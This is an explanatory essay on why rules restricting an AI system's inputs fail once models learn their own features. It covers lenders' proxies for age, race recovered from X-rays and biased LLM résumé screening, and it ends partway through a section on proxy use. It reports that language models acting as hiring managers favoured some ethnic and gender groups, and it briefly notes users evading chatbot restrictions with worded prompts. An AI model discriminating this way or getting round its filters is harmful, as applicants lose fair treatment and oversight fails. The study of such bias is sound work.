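# Why rules about an AI system's inputs fail when the system learns its own features

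## Checking what goes into a system and checking what comes out

Regulators, and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, try to control those systems at two points. They can restrict what a system receives, such as the facts about an applicant that a lender's model may use, the requests a chatbot may answer, or the texts a developer may use to build a model. Or they can examine what the system produces, usually over many cases, and object to the results. Restricting inputs worked well when people wrote the systems by hand. Developers now build most AI systems by having a computer learn from many past examples how to combine the inputs, and it is much less clear whether restricting those inputs still prevents the intended harm.

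### One application, two lenders

A 64-year-old woman applies for a loan. Her first lender uses a scorecard, a table of points that a credit officer wrote. This scorecard is hypothetical, but similar ones are common.

| Line on the card | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $40,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Two years or more in present job | 20 | 20 |
| No missed payment in three years | 35 | 35 |
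| Owns a home | 15 | 0 |
| Aged 62 or over | −10 | −10 |
| Total (80 needed) | | 75 |

She falls five points short. Without the age line, she has 85, enough for the loan. Deleting that line also removes age from the score completely, because the score is a sum and age appeared in only one term. Any two applicants who match on the other four lines then get the same score, whatever their ages.

Real scoring systems have this property by design. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), they avoid interactions between inputs, so each line contributes its points regardless of the others. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces the method back at least to criminal justice work in the 1920s. It also reprints a table for sleep apnea screening that subtracts six points if the patient is female. Anyone who wanted to remove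 sex from that score could see which row to delete.

Her second lender uses a model that learns from past loans. These training data pair each borrower's inputs with what happened to the loan. The inputs are again facts about the borrower and the loan, and the output is a predicted chance of default, which sets the price. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, a law review article on credit pricing, simulated such a lender with real Boston mortgage applications and artificial default records. Its model learned from 2,000 borrowers, with more than forty facts about each. Someone sets the weight of each line on a traditional scorecard in advance, but Gillis stresses that here the algorithm itself picks the inputs and the weights.

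Suppose this lender deletes age too and trains the model again. Training searches for the combination of remaining inputs that best predicts default. If age helps predict default and the remaining inputs contain information about age, the model will tend to use that information. Gillis imagines a lender that predicts default from people's Amazon purchases. In this example, older borrowers differ from younger ones in both what they buy and how they repay, so the model in effect infers their age from their purchases.

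Complexity alone does not explain this. If a statistician had fitted the scorecard's points to past loans, and refitted them after crossing out the age line, the points for home ownership or job tenure would probably shift to make up for some of the lost information. On the handwritten card, the other four numbers stay where the officer put them, so the deletion is clean. Many working scorecards fall between these two kinds. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes an industry-style card with 16 variables, for which an algorithm proposes how to cut each variable into bands and an analyst then corrects the bands by hand. In exchange for that control, the card misses patterns in which several inputs matter jointly. Lenders want machine learning because it catches those patterns.

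The model's stand-in for age is a learned feature, which is a quantity that a model computes from its inputs because this proved useful in training, and which no person specified. Many current systems are neural networks. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes these as layers of connected units that process inputs and pass results to further units, with training adjusting the units until the network performs its task. The numbers a network computes between input and output are its activations, and learned features are patterns in them. These patterns have no labels, so an inspector can't find out whether a network has learned something close to age by looking for a feature marked "age".

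Age is also a protected trait, a characteristic, like race or sex, that the law forbids using as the basis for certain decisions. An input that carries information about a protected trait is a proxy for it, and so is a set of inputs that carries such information only in combination. A common measure of how much information the inputs carry is the AUC (area under the curve), which scores how well a model separates two groups. If a model predicts from applicants' other data which of them are older, the AUC is the share of randomly chosen pairs, each with one older and one younger applicant, that it ranks correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

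US credit regulations let a statistical scoring system use age, provided that it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. On a scorecard, an inspector can check this by looking for a minus sign on one line. A trained model has no pre-assigned weights to read, and Gillis finds it unclear how a lender could show that it had complied.

### Input rules and output tests

An input rule is one that a company satisfies by showing that a system's inputs include or exclude something. There are three main kinds. Variable lists restrict which facts a model may use; some forbid the protected trait, some also forbid its proxies, and some permit only variables that a regulator has approved. Prompt filters are programs that screen requests to a chatbot and block those the model may not answer. Training-data rules limit what a developer may put into the training set, or require the developer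 to record where the data came from.

An output test checks what a system decides or produces, usually over many cases. For the two lenders, it might compare the prices offered to older and younger applicants who are equally likely to repay.

| | Input rule | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest use | Before training (variables, data) or before the model answers (prompts) | Once a working model exists |
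| Evidence needed | The variable list, the prompt, or the data and their records | Many outputs, a way to sort them (by age group, say), and a standard for judging them |
| Main cost | Small for a short list, large for a huge training set | Collecting data, repeating the test, settling the standard |
| Left open | Whether the harm arrives by another route | Cases outside the test, and harms that nobody measured |

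Input rules appeal to regulators because an inspector can apply them before anyone has been refused a loan. Credit regulators who looked at results have traditionally had to wait until lenders charged real borrowers. Input rules now have less of an advantage, because a pricing algorithm is complete before it has any customers. A regulator can run it on hypothetical borrowers and examine the prices, as Gillis proposes.

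The other attraction of checking inputs is that nobody has to agree on a measure of fairness. A regulator can check whether a variable is on a list without deciding what makes a set of prices discriminatory. Checking prices requires a standard, and Gillis declines to supply an exact one because the criteria remain in dispute. Gillis instead offers two questions that a test could answer: do similar borrowers get similar terms, and has the gap between groups grown or shrunk compared with the old way of pricing? The answers can conflict, since a new model might narrow the overall gap while charging some similar borrowers different rates.

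This difficulty appears in US fair lending, where institutions have tested for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on 35 interviews with people across the field, found that firms share some basic practices but vary widely in how they run the tests. It credits government supervisors with keeping the programs going. Supervisors can also withdraw that support. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the US consumer finance regulator finalized a rule in April 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact under the main federal statute on equal access to credit. Disparate impact is the branch of discrimination law based on statistical results.

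### An older choice between means and ends

Regulators of factories, pipelines and aircraft have long faced a version of this choice. A prescriptive rule specifies what a firm must do. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) defines a performance-based rule as one that requires certain outcomes and leaves the method to the firm. For an offshore oil platform, a prescriptive rule requires a particular device for separating oil from water, while a performance-based rule limits the oil in the platform's discharge.

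The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) calls these labels ambiguous and often misleading. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* replaces them with two questions, whether a rule requires a means or an end and whether it targets one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. An input rule requires a means and targets a single contributor. An output test checks ends, but it becomes a performance standard only when the law attaches a duty to the result.

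Much of what this literature reports also applies to AI systems. According to the National Academies, means-based rules are clear and easy to monitor but further from the harm that prompted them, while ends-based rules are closer to the harm but can be costly or unreliable to verify. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of officials and researchers, found that inspectors were comfortable with hardware checklists but uneasy about judging how well a facility performs. Some firms, especially small ones, prefer to be told exactly what to do. Outcome rules can fail too. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, describes medicine bottles that met a child-resistance standard but were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open.

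Trained models raise a problem that the older cases lack. When a lender removes a variable and retrains, the rest of the model adjusts in whatever way improves prediction, whereas a plant does not rearrange itself to bypass a safety valve that a regulator requires. Coglianese and Crum make a different objection to prescriptive rules for AI, which is that general-purpose models have too many uses for any regulator to foresee. They allow that prescription can sometimes work for fixed technology with a single function, but the trouble with deleting age still arises in a loan model, which has a single function.

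### The argument behind an input rule

People who defend input rules rarely explain why removing an item should prevent a harm. The reasoning has three premises, where C stands for whatever the rule is meant to address.

1. The harm occurs only if the system draws on C.
2. C reaches the system only through items that can be listed.
3. An inspector can recognise those items.

Therefore, removing the items prevents the harm.

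The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. The premises are true for the handwritten card when the harm is marking an applicant down because of her age. In that case C is age, which enters through one line, labelled "aged 62 or over".

The same structure applies to the other families. With a prompt filter, C might be a request for help making a poison, which reaches the model through the wording of the prompt, where the filter is supposed to detect it. With a training-data rule, C might be a habit the developer does not want the model to acquire, which reaches the model through documents that a reviewer is supposed to be able to identify.

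Each premise can fail separately. Premise 2 fails for the lender with the purchase histories, because hundreds of purchases that appear on nobody's list together reveal age. Premise 3 is doubtful there too, because no single purchase looks like information about age. Coglianese and Crum note that chatbot users get past a company's restrictions with a few cleverly worded prompts, and premise 3 is the weak point in that case as well. Premise 1 can fail even for a system written by hand. A credit score that counts loan payments but ignores rent will understate the reliability of people who have always paid their rent and never had a loan. If those people belong disproportionately to one racial group, that group will get lower scores even though race played no part in the calculation. Whether this counts as the harm in question depends on the rule's purpose, so premise 1 can't be checked for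 a rule whose purpose was never settled.

If the premise fails, removing the items no longer guarantees that the harm will be avoided, although the harm may still not happen. We then have to ask how much evidence against harm a pass still provides.

### False assurance

Several participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarize thought that a prescriptive standard could be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, because nobody may know what level of safety it delivers. More exactly, if the chance of harm given that a system has passed a check is nearly the same as it would have been without the check, any confidence people draw from the pass is false assurance.

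In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 handwritten scorecards mark older applicants down for their age, 190 through an explicit age line and 10 in some obscure way. An inspector rejects every card with an age line. Of the 810 that pass, 10 are harmful, so the share of harmful cards falls from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent. Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 trained models are also harmful, but only 10 use age openly and the other 190 reconstruct it from other inputs. The same inspection rejects 10 models. Of the 990 that pass, 190 are harmful, so the share falls only to 19.2 percent.

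Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says what made the difference:

P(harm | pass) = P(harm) × P(pass | harm) / P(pass)

A system that passes inspection is less likely to be harmful only to the extent that harmful systems pass less often than systems in general. Among the scorecards, 5 percent of the harmful ones pass, compared with 81 percent overall. Among the trained models, the figures are 95 and 99 percent. This is true no matter how strictly the inspector applies the rule.

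If anything, the calculation overstates the benefit of the input rule, because it assumes that rejected systems are never resubmitted. A real lender would delete the prohibited variable and apply again. Deleting it fixes a scorecard, but a trained model may then reconstruct age from the other inputs. If all ten resubmitted models do this, the chance of harm among approved models returns to 20 percent, the same as before inspection.

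Companies do reassure people by saying that their systems pass this kind of check. When Goldman Sachs faced a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times his wife's, it answered, as Gillis recounts, that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gender may well have been absent from the list of variables, but the other variables, taken together, may still have revealed her sex. Gillis calls this kind of neutrality a façade.

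The same definition applies to output tests. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides from its diesel cars for seven years, though those limits applied to emissions and left the engineering to the company.

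## How a model recovers information it was not given

Input rules also rest on the assumption that forbidden information reaches the system only through inputs that someone can list. A careful lender who deletes age might therefore measure how closely each remaining input tracks age and delete the closest ones too. This would catch an obvious substitute, such as years since leaving school. It would miss inputs that predict age weakly on their own but strongly together, and inputs that predict it only when a model combines them.

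### Weak clues add up

Suppose half of all applicants are older and half are younger, and the lender has 25 yes/no facts about each applicant. For every fact, 60 percent of older applicants answer yes and 60 percent of younger applicants answer no. Because the age groups and the answers are both evenly split, each fact's correlation with age group is the share of applicants who fit this pattern minus the share who don't, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect match. A lender who deletes every input with a correlation above 0.3 keeps all 25.

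Now guess each applicant's age group by majority vote: older if 13 or more answers are yes. If the facts are independent of each other within each age group, the chance of a correct guess is

P(correct) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to k = 25

where k is the number of facts that match the applicant's true group, and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k those are. The sum is about 0.85. With 101 such facts, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

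The vote improves with more facts because the expected number of matches grows faster than the random variation around it. With 25 facts, the expected number of matches is 15 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so the majority is wrong only if the count falls roughly one standard deviation below its expected value. With 101 facts, it must fall about two below. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, a survey of how to choose inputs for a model, make the same point about continuous measurements, where averaging n independent ones reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Any model that adds up weighted inputs, including a refitted scorecard, can learn such a vote without anyone programming it.

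Real inputs overlap, though, which makes the vote less accurate. If all 25 facts were copies of one fact, the vote would be right 60 percent of the time, no better than a single answer. The figures in the middle column below are approximate and are based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between every pair of facts within each age group.

| Number of facts | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Identical copies |
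|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 73% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74% | 60% |

When a model combines many facts to infer a trait, even a slight correlation between their errors limits its accuracy, because shared errors do not average out. So a long list of inputs doesn't guarantee that the model can recover the trait. That depends on how many separate sources of evidence the list contains.

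Correlation between inputs can also help a model recover missing information. Suppose older people keep their homes warmer, but heating bills depend mostly on the local climate. Climate alone doesn't predict age if the mix of ages is the same everywhere, and the bill alone predicts it only weakly. A model given both can subtract the effect of climate from the bill, and the remainder predicts age much better. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a similar case, in which an input that is useless by itself improves the separation between two groups when combined with a second input. Deleting the bill would prevent the recovery here, but a screen based on each input's separate correlation with age might keep both.

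### Clues that mean nothing alone

In an extreme case, two inputs together determine the trait even though neither is related to it on its own. For example, an applicant might be older exactly when the answers to two yes/no questions differ, with all four combinations of answers equally common.

| First fact | Second fact | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Younger |
| No | Yes | Older |
| Yes | No | Older |
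| Yes | Yes | Younger |

Half the people who answer yes to the first question are older, and so are half of those who answer no. The same is true of the second question. Each answer alone therefore has zero correlation with age, but the two together determine it without error. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". Guyon and Elisseeff note that it extends to any number of inputs, and in the longer versions the trait can't be predicted until every input is known. Checking every single input and every pair can therefore still miss the trait. Forty inputs make 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and about a trillion subsets in all.

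A scorecard that only adds up points cannot exploit an exclusive-or, because no choice of points for the two answers separates the groups. Lenders lose this protection when they move to models that look for joint patterns. An exact exclusive-or is a constructed case and probably rare in loan files, but milder versions are common. For example, an applicant who lives alone is likely to be young in a district of student flats and old in a retirement town.

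The lender can screen for both kinds of clue by training a second model to predict age from all the permitted inputs at once and measuring its AUC. This estimates the inputs' proxy capacity, meaning how well someone could reconstruct the protected trait from them. The lender needs a sample of people whose ages it knows. A low AUC is less reassuring if the second model is weak, because a better one might recover more.

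### Why training brings the trait back

The lender's main model was built only to predict default, but it may act as if it had also worked out people's ages. A short probability argument explains why.

Let Y be the outcome, 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 if not. Let X be all the inputs the model receives about that borrower, and let A be the protected trait, whose possible values a are here "older" and "younger". E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with inputs X, in other words their default rate. A flexible model that training pushes towards the smallest squared error will approach this average if it has enough data. The people who share the inputs X divide into age groups, so their overall default rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by the size of each group:

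E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(A = a | X) × E[Y | X, A = a]

The symbol Σₐ means a sum over the possible values of the trait. P(A = a | X) is the share of people with inputs X who belong to group a. E[Y | X, A = a] is the default rate among people in group a with inputs X, which is also the best prediction for a model that receives the trait.

Suppose that among borrowers with the same inputs, older ones default 20 percent of the time and younger ones 10 percent. If half of these borrowers are older, the trait-blind model predicts 15 percent for everyone. If 98 percent are older, it predicts 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 10 = 19.8 percent, close to the 20 percent that a model with access to age would predict for an older applicant. If only 2 percent are older, it predicts 10.2 percent, close to the 10 percent that a model with access to age would predict for a younger applicant.

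Let p be the share who are older and d the gap between the two groups' default rates. The blind prediction differs from the aware one by (1 − p) × d for an older applicant, which approaches 0 as p approaches 1, and by p × d for a younger applicant, which approaches 0 as p does. Enough weak clues can bring p very close to 0 or 1. In the example with 101 independent facts, each yes multiplies the odds that the applicant is older by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. For someone with 61 yeses and 40 noes, the odds are 1.5^21, or nearly 5,000 to 1.

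The difference also vanishes when d is zero. If older and younger people with the same inputs default at the same rate, that rate comes out of the sum as a common factor, the shares add up to 1, and the prediction is the same whatever p is. Recovering age would then not improve the prediction. In general, for people with inputs X, leaving out the trait adds p(1 − p)d² to the average squared error. Because training reduces error, it favours features that separate older from younger borrowers where d is large, but not where d is zero.

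A lender cannot show that age is irrelevant just by adding it back to the inputs and finding that accuracy does not improve. Age may have no bearing on default once the other inputs are known, or those inputs may have already revealed the borrower's age, making the extra column redundant.

Researchers call leaving out the trait "fairness through unawareness". *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports two standard complaints, that other variables can encode group membership and that the omission may make predictions worse for every group. The formula suggests that the second problem shrinks as the first grows. Omitting the trait changes the predictions and makes them less accurate where the other inputs leave the trait uncertain, but has almost no effect where they reveal it.

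In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) in effect tested whether models can recover a protected trait they were not given. They trained models without the trait on seven datasets popular in fairness research, using both the original training labels and a biased version in which they had changed every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group to an unfavourable one. They left the test data unchanged. A model can direct this bias at the disadvantaged group only if it can infer from the other inputs who belongs to it. The table gives the AUC for recovering each trait from those inputs, and the gap between the groups in how often the model correctly identified favourable cases after training on the original labels and on the altered ones.

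| Data | Trait left out | AUC for the trait | Gap, original labels | Gap, altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment records | Ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Reoffending records | Ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| German credit records | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Income records | Gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Local crime rates | Ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
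| Income records | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The prejudice produced barely any gap between the groups when the inputs revealed little about the trait. In the employment data, it also lowered the model's hit rate for the advantaged group, which is the averaging that the formula predicts. When the inputs did reveal the trait, the prejudice fell accurately on the targeted group, even though the models had no column for it. None of this requires a neural network, since the models for the six rows of tabular records were logistic regressions, which are little more than weighted sums.

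The same experiment partly supports input rules. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, the altered labels did less damage as the AUC fell, most visibly for gender in the income data. Deletion can work, but they judged their progress by measuring what the remaining inputs jointly revealed, and a fixed list of forbidden variables includes no such measurement.

### Race in medical images

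A person can read through the list of inputs in a loan file, but an X-ray is a grid of brightness values, none of which means anything on its own. The best-known demonstration that a model can recover information it was not given comes from such images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. Radiologists had generally assumed this was almost impossible, and they perform at chance when they try, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

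The study used nine datasets. Three were collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, and the others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray results held up when the researchers trained a network on one hospital's images and tested it on another's, so a quirk of one archive is unlikely to explain them.

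Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks could be inferring race from patient characteristics such as build, which may differ on average between Black and White patients. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Diagnoses reached 0.61 at most, and breast density combined with age also reached 0.61. Three models given age, sex, disease and build together scored 0.64 to 0.65, while the networks given the images scored above 0.95.

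They also damaged the images to find out where the information was:

- They filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. The networks still performed well on images that the radiologists among the researchers could not recognise as X-rays. The opposite filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes detail, did serious harm only once the images were badly degraded.
- Shrinking the images made little difference down to 160 by 160 pixels. Some signal remained even at 4 by 4.
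- They cut each image into a grid of nine patches. Removing any one patch had little effect, and in most cases a single patch was almost as good as the whole image.
- They covered the regions that seemed to matter most to the network's prediction. The AUC fell, but not below 0.67.

Weak, scattered clues would produce this pattern. If a rule ordered a hospital to remove the part of the image that reveals race, there would be no single part to remove. The researchers concluded that making such models "colorblind" could be impossible.

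The study ruled out only the explanations it could measure, and it reports that a combination of these and other features might account for part of the result. One experiment with training data balanced for disease produced a noticeably lower AUC of 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other figures suggest. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could lower the score by itself.

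Later work has found at least part of the missing explanation. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced some of the signal to how technicians take and process the images. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how sets of radiology images differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. This is in some tension with the 2022 study, whose models still performed well when the images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. The disagreement hardly affects the second premise, since the model recovers race without it being a listed input in either case. It does affect the choice of remedy, because a hospital can standardise its machine settings but can't change its patients' anatomy.

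The signal is sometimes concentrated in part of the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) studied heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched for age and sex. A network identified race correctly 96 percent of the time from the full images, but only 55 percent of the time, close to guessing, from images cropped tightly around the heart. When the researchers blurred the heart and left everything else, accuracy was still 91 percent. Most of the information lay in surrounding fat and in imaging artefacts that a cardiologist doesn't need. A rule to supply only the heart would have removed nearly everything this network used to recognise race, but the researchers needed an experiment to establish that.

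A larger limitation of the 2022 result is that its networks learned race from labelled examples. That shows the images contain information about race, but a network trained to find pneumonia has no race labels to learn from. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze it, and measured how well a small add-on classifier could predict race from its learned features. The AUC was about 0.64. This is not directly comparable with the 2022 result, because they included Hispanic patients as a fourth group and took several precautions against bias in training. Still, the drop from well above 0.9 is what one would expect if training keeps information about race mainly where it helps with the diagnosis. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on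 another hospital's scans, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference on scans from the original source.

MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that diagnostic models are very good at predicting gender and age, although nobody trained them to. In October 2026, *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* described a model that labels features of skin conditions in photographs. The people who prepared its training data had marked redness far less often on dark skin than on light skin with the same disease, with an odds ratio of 0.17, where 1 would mean no difference. The model never received skin type as an input, but its own labels had an odds ratio of 0.25. Skin colour is visible in a photograph, so this recovery is easier to explain than the recovery of race from an X-ray. It is also closer to what a regulator should expect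 in practice, where a model learns a human habit along with the task.

### Résumés without names

Employers remove names, photographs and other identifying details from applications before a person or program evaluates them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when a large language model screens the applications.

Researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and had a language model write one plausible résumé for each, without a name or personal details. They then added four lines to each résumé giving the applicant's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The lines came in 40 versions, five for each combination of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. For instance, one version lists English and Tamil, and another mentions baking pastries. Including the originals,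 there were 4,100 résumés, and all applicants for the same job had the same qualifications and work history.

When asked to guess applicants' ethnicity and gender, the models were nearly always right. The researchers measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

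Removing the lines one at a time showed that the model inferred the two traits in different ways. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the language line to infer ethnicity, scoring about 0.97 or higher with it and 0.13 without any of the lines. To infer gender, it combined several clues. Languages alone gave a score of 0.47, the same as no information. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. A longer list of deletions would have caught the single strong proxy for ethnicity, but gender behaved much more like the majority vote.

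The researchers chose these lines to be recognisable and told the models to guess from stereotypes. When 32 professionals in Singapore were given all four lines, they also guessed well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. The study therefore shows that the usual anonymisation leaves in information an ordinary reader would notice, but it doesn't show the superhuman perception found with X-rays.

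Tan and colleagues then had 18 models, the newest from late 2025, act as hiring managers. In one test, a model chose between a résumé with the four lines and the same résumé without them. The added lines helped every group, but by different amounts. In occupations with a balance of men and women, the models preferred the version with the lines 65 percent of the time for Chinese-associated résumés, 61 percent for Caucasian, 59 percent for Malay and 58 percent for Indian. In another test, the models scored each résumé separately out of 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The qualifications were equal, so the groups should have tied, but the best and worst differed by about 6 percentage points on average. Male-associated résumés ranked above female-associated ones in all four ethnic groups. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably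 narrow the gaps.

A robotics club can indicate an applicant's skills as well as gender, so the researchers repeated the first test on four of the models with résumés that differed only in the language line, for jobs that did not require any particular language. The version with the Chinese-associated language won most often in all four, though the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 13. The experiment does not show whether the models relied on an inferred ethnicity or simply rated Mandarin more highly than Tamil. Because the résumés were synthetic and their cues unusually plain, the researchers present the gaps as a measure of how susceptible the models are, not as an estimate of discrimination in actual hiring.

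## Information a model holds and information it uses

A lender could accept all of these experiments and still object that recovering a trait harms nobody. Someone might be able to work out an applicant's age from the numbers inside a model that predicts default, but the model's predictions may not depend on age at all. Similarly, a radiologist can usually tell whether a chest X-ray shows a man or a woman, and still looks for the same signs of pneumonia in both. The objection concerns the first premise behind an input rule, that the harm occurs only if the system uses the trait. If that premise is right, a model that holds information about the trait without using it may be harmless.

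*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines whether networks that detect disease can hold information about race without using it. Most layers of such a network turn the image into a list of numbers (1,024 in the paper's main model). The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether the patient has the disease. If the list contains information about race but the weights cancel it out, that information has no effect on the prediction.

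### Three ways two tasks can relate

Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the problem. In their example, a model receives two measurements of each item, x₁ and x₂, and learns to tell blue items from orange ones. The question is whether it also uses the item's shape, a cross or a circle.

In the simplest case, colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. The colour model can discard x₂, and then nobody can recover shape from what it learned. In a second case, both tasks need both measurements but combine them differently. If colour depends on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂, the colour model has to keep both numbers, so anyone can compute shape from them even though the model doesn't use shape in its answers. In a third case, nearly all the blue items are crosses, so a model that tells the colours apart also mostly tells the shapes apart.

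In a medical version of this example, disease takes the place of colour and race takes the place of shape. A hospital should avoid a model for which predicting disease amounts to predicting race, but a model could be safe if it bases its diagnosis on features that also happen to reveal race.

A common test cannot distinguish these two models. The tester freezes the network and trains a new last layer to predict race from the same list of numbers. Gichoya and colleagues used a version of this test, as did Sutariya and Petersen. Failure is informative because a model can't use information its features lack, but success shows only that some set of weights can extract race. The tester trained those weights for that purpose, so the result doesn't show whether the weights that produce the diagnosis use race.

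Glocker and colleagues ran the test on four networks, two of which had learned nothing about disease, to show how little a success means. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the others in one X-ray dataset.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
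| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it can't have learned to diagnose people by race, yet it scored as well as the disease detectors. Even the untrained network did far better than guessing. When a test flags almost every network, the risk is false alarm rather than false assurance, because a positive result hardly changes the chance that a given model uses race.

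### What the diagnoses showed

Glocker and colleagues provided better evidence, using two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which together contain about 310,000 scans from 86,000 patients. More than three quarters of the scans in each collection came from White patients. The researchers focused on two outputs, "no finding" (no sign of disease) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), and set one decision threshold for all patients so that the overall false positive rate was 20 percent.

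At that threshold, the models gave Black patients a false "no finding" more often than White patients, an error that can send a sick person home, and missed more of the Black patients' effusions. But the Black patients in these collections were also younger on average, and fewer of their scans showed an effusion (33 percent, against 41 percent for White patients, in CheXpert). Differences like these can shift error rates even if a model does not use race. The researchers therefore resampled the test set with replacement so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease.

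| Result | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| False "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling the test set almost eliminated the gap in "no finding", so that gap had mostly reflected which patients were in the set. The gap in effusions did not change. The model's use of race could explain it, but so could the small number of Black patients in the training data, or past misdiagnoses recorded in the labels, which resampling cannot correct.

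The researchers next trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, with a separate last layer for each. If race helped to detect disease, training the network to predict race explicitly should have improved its diagnoses, but it did not. This result is ambiguous in the same way as adding age back to a lender's inputs, because the original network might already have learned to infer race. If it had, the freezing test should have recovered race from the disease network about as well as the joint network predicted it, but the test's AUC was about 0.17 lower.

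Finally, they examined the features directly using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In the disease network, the main direction separated the healthy from the sick, with no visible pattern by race or sex. There was a pattern by age, as expected, since older people are more often ill. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. This is roughly how the features would be arranged if two tasks used the same features to reach separate answers.

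Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used the information it held, but warned that their plots could miss weak relationships. Their statistical tests found that the effusion scores of Black patients were distributed differently from those of other patients. The lender's objection is therefore well supported for the "no finding" label but unproven for effusion. The most persuasive part of the case is the comparison of error rates on resampled data, which tests the model's outputs.

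### Proxy capacity and proxy use

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) build a legal framework on this distinction, which they credit to the computer scientist Michael Tschantz. Besides proxy capacity, they look for proxy use, which means that the model's decision depends on the reconstructed trait. They give the example of face photographs, from which a modern model could probably predict skin colour, though a system built on them does not necessarily rely on skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. To test for use, they propose changing only the proxy and checking whether the decision changes.

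An earlier definition is more demanding about where the two properties occur. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program and split it into an intermediate calculation and the rest. The program has proxy use if a single intermediate calculation is both closely associated with the trait and influential on the output. They measure the two properties as follows, where P is the result of the intermediate calculation and Z is the trait:

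association = 1 − [H(P | Z) + H(Z | P)] / H(P, Z)

influence = the chance that the decision changes when one person's P is replaced by a random other person's

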